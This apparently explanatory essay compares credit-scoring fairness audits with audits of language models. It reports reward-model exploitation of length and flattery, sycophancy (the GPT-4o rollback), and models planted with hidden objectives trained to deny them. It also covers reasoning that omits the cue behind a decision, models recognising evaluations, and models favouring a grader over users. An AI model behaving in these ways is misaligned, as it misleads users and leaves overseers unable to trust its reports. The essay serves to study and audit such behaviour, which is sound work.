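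Priest also found that two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Most of this variation followed no consistent pattern by age, education or class, so group averages conceal it. A fixed credit formula gives two people with the same recorded facts the same score, however they write. With a language model, a customer might lose a refund because of a trivial choice of words, even if no group as a whole does worse.

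These results conflict less than they seem, because names, dialect and writing style are different signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and co-authors, who found that different signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. So a model can pass a test based on names but fail one based on dialect.

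### How a reward model learns

Developers usually want a chatbot to be helpful, accurate and polite, but no database records these qualities. Many of them therefore train a reward model, which scores another model's answers and steers its training:

1. People, or sometimes another AI model, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
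3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The standard formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

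p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Logistic regression uses the same curve in credit scoring, but the target there is loan default instead of a human choice. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the recorded choices show which answer people preferred but not why. If longer answers tend to win because they are more accurate, the reward model may learn to reward length.

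Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and the longer of two answers is more accurate 60% of the time. A reward model that could measure length but not accuracy would score the longer answer 0.405 higher, because that difference makes p equal to 60%. Length is a proxy for accuracy here, as the phone is for hidden savings in the phone example.

The fourth step can make this modest error much worse. Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, with a setting β that controls the strength of the penalty. The best result that training can then achieve is

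new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If the chatbot originally wrote long and short answers equally often and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of a long answer to about 58 to 1, or 98% of answers, even though length was only a weak sign of what annotators wanted. A model trained on underwriters' decisions can similarly turn their moderate preference for prestigious jobs into a strict rule. But the reward model's scores also change what the chatbot writes, and it can easily add words without improving accuracy. Training a chatbot to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes without anyone planning it, whereas borrowers have to work out how to game a credit score.

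### Length, formatting and flattery

Real reward models make this mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people in preference datasets choose longer answers more often, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and co-authors trained chatbots with a reward based on length alone, which reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model that ordinary reward models had achieved. Some of the apparent improvement in quality may therefore have been only an increase in length.

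Some questions need a long answer, so length is not always an unwanted proxy. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts by Bu and co-authors to reduce the influence of length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but the reward models also became worse at predicting people's choices overall. On questions where annotators favoured the longer answer, the models' failure rate more than doubled. A lender faces a similar problem with the overdraft flag.

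An auditor can separate length from quality by looking for pairs in which the longer answer is worse. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, such as headings and bullet points, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that chooses the longer answer in these pairs is probably relying on appearance. Lenders can rarely run such a clean test, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

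Reward models can also reward agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models by adding a suggested answer to the user's question and checking whether the reward model still preferred the correct answer. All five showed sycophancy, though the four newer ones showed much less than the oldest. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that a chatbot trained on such preferences may reinforce a user's biases and fail to give objective information.

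Written principles don't necessarily keep unwanted proxies out of a reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the Gemma model compared answers using the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

OpenAI had this problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward signal that limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly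 off.

Reward models can also penalise a dialect, which, unlike length or flattery, can be a proxy for race. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared how reward models treat African American English and mainstream American English. The models predicted human preferences less accurately for texts in African American English, by 4% on average, and often gave those texts lower scores. One likely reason is that the dialect is scarce in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Borrowers with thin credit files have a similar disadvantage, because lenders have little data about them. But a chatbot trained with a biased reward model can also learn to avoid the dialect in its own writing.

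### The coin at the end of the level

The models discussed so far produce scores, labels or text, but unwanted proxies have also been studied in a program that takes actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level.

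The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward, so no one could tell from its training record which of the two it had learned. Langosco and co-authors call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. When they placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the program missed it much less often.

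A scorer that relies on old phones has learned a similar shortcut. If the lender moves to a country where phone age is unrelated to group membership, the scorer's predictions will get worse, and the lender will eventually see this in its repayment records. The game-playing program shows, as a credit score can't, that a model can act skillfully toward the wrong objective. It carried out a long series of well-chosen actions and arrived at the wrong place, so testing how well it jumps would not have revealed the problem.

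The researchers could also move the coin and leave everything else in the game unchanged, whereas a lender can't give savings to randomly chosen applicants to see whether their phones still predict default. The correlation in the game was perfect during training, but correlations in lending rarely are, so an auditor of a credit model can usually find some people for whom the proxy and the real cause differ.

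The program may not have had a goal in any strong sense, only a learned habit of moving right. The result is the same for someone who wanted the coin, but the distinction matters for predicting the behavior of more capable systems. If a wall blocked the way, a system with a goal might find another route, while one with only a habit would probably fail.

### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering the training data doesn't always stop a language model from acquiring an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and co-authors (2025) instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the responses that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

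Training on numbers also passed on a more worrying trait. The researchers had trained a model to write insecure code, and it had begun giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a copy on the remaining numbers. The copy still gave harmful answers to about 10% of test questions, while copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

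A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose the original model multiplies inputs x by weights w, and the owl-loving version has slightly different weights, w + d. Their outputs for the same input differ by d·x. If the copy starts at w and takes one small training step to imitate the owl-loving version, its movement in the direction of d is proportional to

(d·x)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the copy away from the trait, whatever the input is about. Cloud and co-authors prove a similar result for neural networks when both models start with the same weights and the step is small.

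The effect requires a shared starting point. In the experiments, numbers from one type of model generally did not transmit the trait to a different type. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, apparently because they had started from the same weights. The second model also had to train on the numbers, because reading them in a prompt did not transmit the trait.

Deleting every mention of owls, like deleting race from a loan file, fails because the remaining data still carry a signal. In lending, phones, schools and postcodes correlate with race because of how people live, so any sufficiently flexible credit model can use them, and an auditor who knows borrowers' race can measure the correlation. The numbers, however, have no connection with owls outside the models that produced them. When the researchers had other language models examine the data, those models did not reliably detect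 the traits. A developer would learn more from knowing which model generated the data and whether it shared a starting point with the model in training.

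## Which tests and remedies carry over to general-purpose models

When developers can't find an unwanted trait by reading the training data, they have to examine the trained model, as credit auditors do. Each main method from credit scoring has a counterpart for language models, but some counterparts work much better than others.

| Credit method | What it needs | Counterpart for language models | Evidence so far |
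|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | A way to apply with one fact changed | Prompts that differ in one attribute | Works, but results depend on the rest of the prompt |
| Predicting the trait from the inputs | Lender's records and group labels | Reading the trait from internal calculations | Finds information, not whether the model uses it |
| Statement of reasons | The scoring formula | Written reasoning | Often omits the cue that changed the decision |
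| Search for an alternative model | Cheap retraining and a measure of disparity | Comparing training runs with equal scores | Clear differences in a small model |
| Independent monitor | The lender's cooperation | Evaluators inside AI companies | Began in late 2026 |

### Prompts that differ in one attribute

Testing the effect of changing one fact in an application is easier with a language model than with a lender, because a researcher can submit thousands of invented applications without anyone objecting. But the result may hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

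In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race or sex, asked whether to interview the candidate, and tried four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models they tested. When the researchers kept the same instructions but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

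Leading commercial models of the time had the same weakness. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference, so the cause remains unclear.

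The one-line instruction that closed the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage study might fail once a lender adds its own policies to the prompt. A lender should test the full prompt it plans to use and retest it after any change.

Someone also has to decide which attribute to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice for hiring, lending and university admissions:

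1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test compares how many decisions changed in each direction.

The test statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of applications the model approves only with the attribute, and b is the number it approves only without it. Suppose that among 2,500 loan applications, a is 224 and b is 131. The attribute raises approvals by 93, or 3.7 percentage points, and the statistic is 24.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Testing many attributes would still cause false alarms, so the researchers divide that 5% by the number of attributes. With 50 attributes, the statistic would have to exceed about 10.8.

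This method found effects that earlier manual studies had not looked for, such as those of Spanish fluency and formal writing. It therefore partly solves a problem with test applications in credit, which can only test inputs that someone already suspects. But it still depends on a language model suggesting the right attribute, so it would probably miss a proxy made of 25 harmless-looking facts. About a third of the effects are also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals included zero.

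### Information a model holds but may not use

Upstart's monitor tested whether a lender's inputs could predict race, sex or age. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They train a simple model, called a probe, to predict an applicant's race from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about race.

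A probe may find information in a model that the model's decisions don't depend on. Suppose a model calculates two numbers for each applicant. One is default risk, calculated without using the name, and the other is 1 for a typically Black name and 0 for a typically white one. The model refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 10% and doesn't use the second number. A probe would identify the race suggested by every name, yet changing the name would never change a decision. A model trained to predict all kinds of text can retain information about names whether or not its loan decisions use it. A complicated probe can also work out race from clues that the model never combined.

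To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks did this by finding the direction in which activations differed, on average, between texts about Black and white people. They then edited each activation *v* during the hiring task:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *u* is the direction, with length 1, and v·u measures how far the activation *v* lies along it. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is *b*. Suppose the averages are 6 and 2, so *b* is 4. If a candidate's activation measures 7 along *u*, the edit subtracts 3 in that direction. After the edit, every candidate measures 4, whatever their race. Pope and Sydnor's correction similarly gives every applicant the same value for the protected trait in a credit model.

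The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all, including the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. This is good evidence that the models had been using the information. It is stronger evidence than Tripathy and Buckmann's finding that greatly amplifying a racial signal could change Gemma's loan decisions, because the edit removed a signal that was already there.

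The same technique can test whether an input is a proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing out the race direction, which the researchers had found using other texts, removed most of this preference, so the college must have affected decisions largely through what the models associated with race. The Student Borrower Protection Center's test of Upstart could show that attending Howard raised the price of a loan, but it could not show why.

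An edit can also remove other information that lies in the same direction. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B, the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models tested. A bank that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make such edits, because it has no access to the activations.

### Written reasoning as a statement of reasons

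Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, much as a lender must give a refused applicant a statement of reasons. The same model generates both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning may leave out factors that affected the answer. It is not calculated from the decision in the way that software calculates a Shapley value from a credit formula.

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models whose decisions showed a clear bias and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the signal.

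Arcuschin and colleagues measured such omissions more systematically. They counted an attribute as a hidden bias if it significantly affected decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one test, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, one response described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, while the other described the same debt as outweighed by good credit.

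In hiring, the hidden effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points. Most favoured women or Black candidates, the same direction Karvonen and Marks had found. But models often mentioned the factors that affected them. The researchers recorded no hidden bias for some model-attribute pairs, in 83% of cases because the model mentioned the attribute too often for it to count as hidden.

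Models also fail to mention what influenced their answers in tasks unrelated to race or sex. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These measurements cover models from 2025, and the reasoning of newer models may reveal more or less about what influenced their decisions. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more reliable on difficult tasks that a model can't solve without writing out the steps, but deciding on a loan from a short form isn't such a task. A lender that copied a model's reasoning into its adverse action notices would risk giving false reasons. Auditors can still use the reasoning to find factors to test, as long as they don't treat a failure to mention race as evidence that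 race had no effect.

### Training runs with equal scores

Lenders can look for a fairer model by training thousands of candidates and comparing those that predict equally well. Equally accurate language models can also behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random choices made during this training.

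The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences in which swapping two nouns changes the meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Two sentences that share most of their words often mean the same thing, so a copy could score well on the standard test by using shared words as a proxy for meaning.

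A developer could have chosen the copy that handled swapped nouns best without losing accuracy on the standard test. Lenders try to do the same when they search for a less discriminatory credit model. But the developer would first have had to think of testing swapped nouns. Fair-lending law specifies which groups a lender should compare, while a developer has to identify each unwanted behaviour before searching for a model with less of it.

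Another obstacle is that repeating the full training of a leading language model thousands of times would be too expensive, though a developer could repeat the shorter final stages or compare versions saved during training. No leading developer appears to have published a search like the one at Upstart, with many candidate models, a limit on lost performance and a rule for choosing among them. A developer that ran such a search would have to decide how much performance to give up for better behaviour, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

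### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether an audit works by planting an unwanted objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Credit auditing has no equally direct test of its methods, because nobody knows in advance which proxies a real lender's model contains.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

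Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that people can label.

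This suggests that access matters, as it did when the Massachusetts Attorney General's investigators obtained Earnest's internal records. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited, whereas an ordinary preference dataset does not describe the proxies a model might learn from it.

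A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), tested auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
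|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that inspect or change activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompt-based methods. The auditing agent sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. So sparse autoencoders may not improve an automated audit, even though they have worked for experts.

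Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. With the best tool, audits of one group of document-trained models succeeded 86.6% of the time. Marks and co-authors used documents too, which may have made their teams' task easier. A reward model that learns to favour length from thousands of human choices is more like the models trained on examples, which were harder to audit.

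A failed audit can also mean that the behaviour was never there. *AuditBench* includes smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these before testing a new auditing method. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. The new method worked on all seven, but choosing models with obvious behaviours probably helped.

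### Evaluators inside AI companies

The researchers in these experiments chose how much access to give the teams, but an outside evaluator at an AI company has to negotiate access, as Upstart's monitor did. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff, and likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the Upstart monitor's contract (the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement*, 2020) with the arrangements for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI.

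| | Upstart's monitor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data for the agreed tests, and technical details the monitor judged necessary | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Control of the report | Monitor had the final say | METR publishes its own findings | Transluce has editorial control |
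| Limits on publication | No exact test results or trade secrets | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce may review the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, but it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, whereas Upstart paid its monitor's costs, up to $1.75 million.

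The new terms give evaluators more independence than some had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR needs no such approval at Anthropic, but the company can still withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could at least disclose this and indicate which findings depended on the missing evidence.

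A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted report on how fast AI is speeding up research. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The report isn't about proxies, but an evaluator who found a proxy could face similar limits, as Upstart's monitor did.

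Upstart's contract went further than Transluce's published terms in one respect, because Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. But the contract defined these as alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" without specifying how much accuracy a model could lose, and the parties later disagreed about this. Neither side could enforce the promise in court. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two organisations could only end the agreement, which would free them to sue over fair lending.

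That threat mattered because lending discrimination was already illegal. Evaluators of AI companies have less legal backing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to AI companies. Access and publication can still put pressure on a company, so Gyges's conclusion that METR is no meaningful check may be too strong. But Gyges is right that the comparison with bank examiners is misleading, because the CFPB's examiners were backed by the government's enforcement power when they told lenders to search for better models.

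In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It is too early to judge these evaluations by their results. An evaluator looking for unwanted proxies would want access to the human comparisons used to train the reward model, where a preference for length or flattery would first appear. Testing only the finished model shows what it does, but not which stage of training caused it.

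### What has no equivalent in lending

An auditor can rank, cap or delete a credit model's inputs because the list is fixed. A language model accepts any text, so race can enter through a name, a college, a dialect or a combination of details in a long conversation, and an auditor can only sample the possibilities. Banning an input, the simplest remedy in lending, may therefore leave many other signals of race. It works best where a lender restricts the model to a fixed form, as in the mortgage test in which withholding race removed most of the gap in interest rates.

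The law also settles some questions for credit auditors that developers of general-purpose models have to answer themselves. Race is still a protected trait if a bank uses a chatbot to decide on loans, but no statute lists the correlates that a chatbot may not use when it answers a question about cooking or history. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions and leave open whether it is wrong, which can depend on the context. For example, requiring fluent English may be fair for one job but an excuse to exclude foreigners from another.

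The lack of a repayment record is harder to get around. Retraining Upstart's model within age groups could show whether an input still predicted default, because the records included who had defaulted. The closest equivalent for a helpful answer is a person's judgement, and people may favour long or flattering answers. Some tasks do have independent outcomes: a tester can run a piece of code or check a calculation, and a lender that used a language model could compare its recommendations with later repayments. Proxies are easiest to identify in these tasks, but a model that does well on them may still rely on unwanted proxies in others.

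Unlike a credit formula, a language model can also recognise a test, as Vohra and Ravikiran found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Evaluators can examine records of ordinary use instead, but they need the company's help to do so.

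### Whether a predictor can have an objective

A proxy can harm someone even when the model using it has no goals. A credit scorer only predicts, and so does a reward model or a language model that scores loan applicants. The objection that a credit scorer's faults can't show what a system with goals would do therefore has little force against comparing it with either of them.

The objection is stronger for a model that plans and acts. A scorer that penalises old phones won't start penalising an email provider because it has read that the provider's customers often default. The model that Marks and co-authors trained came closer to doing this when it exploited errors it had only read about. That looks more like pursuing a general aim than repeating a habit. But the researchers deliberately trained it to do so, so the result shows that such a model is possible, not that ordinary training produces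 one.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence from less artificial training. Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. The grader's preferences are a proxy for good work, much as default within a year is a proxy for whether the borrower can afford the loan. Tests borrowed from lending can detect that a model relies on such a proxy. To learn whether the model also pursues the proxy, an evaluator would have to give it a new way to please the grader without doing the task, and see whether the model uses it.
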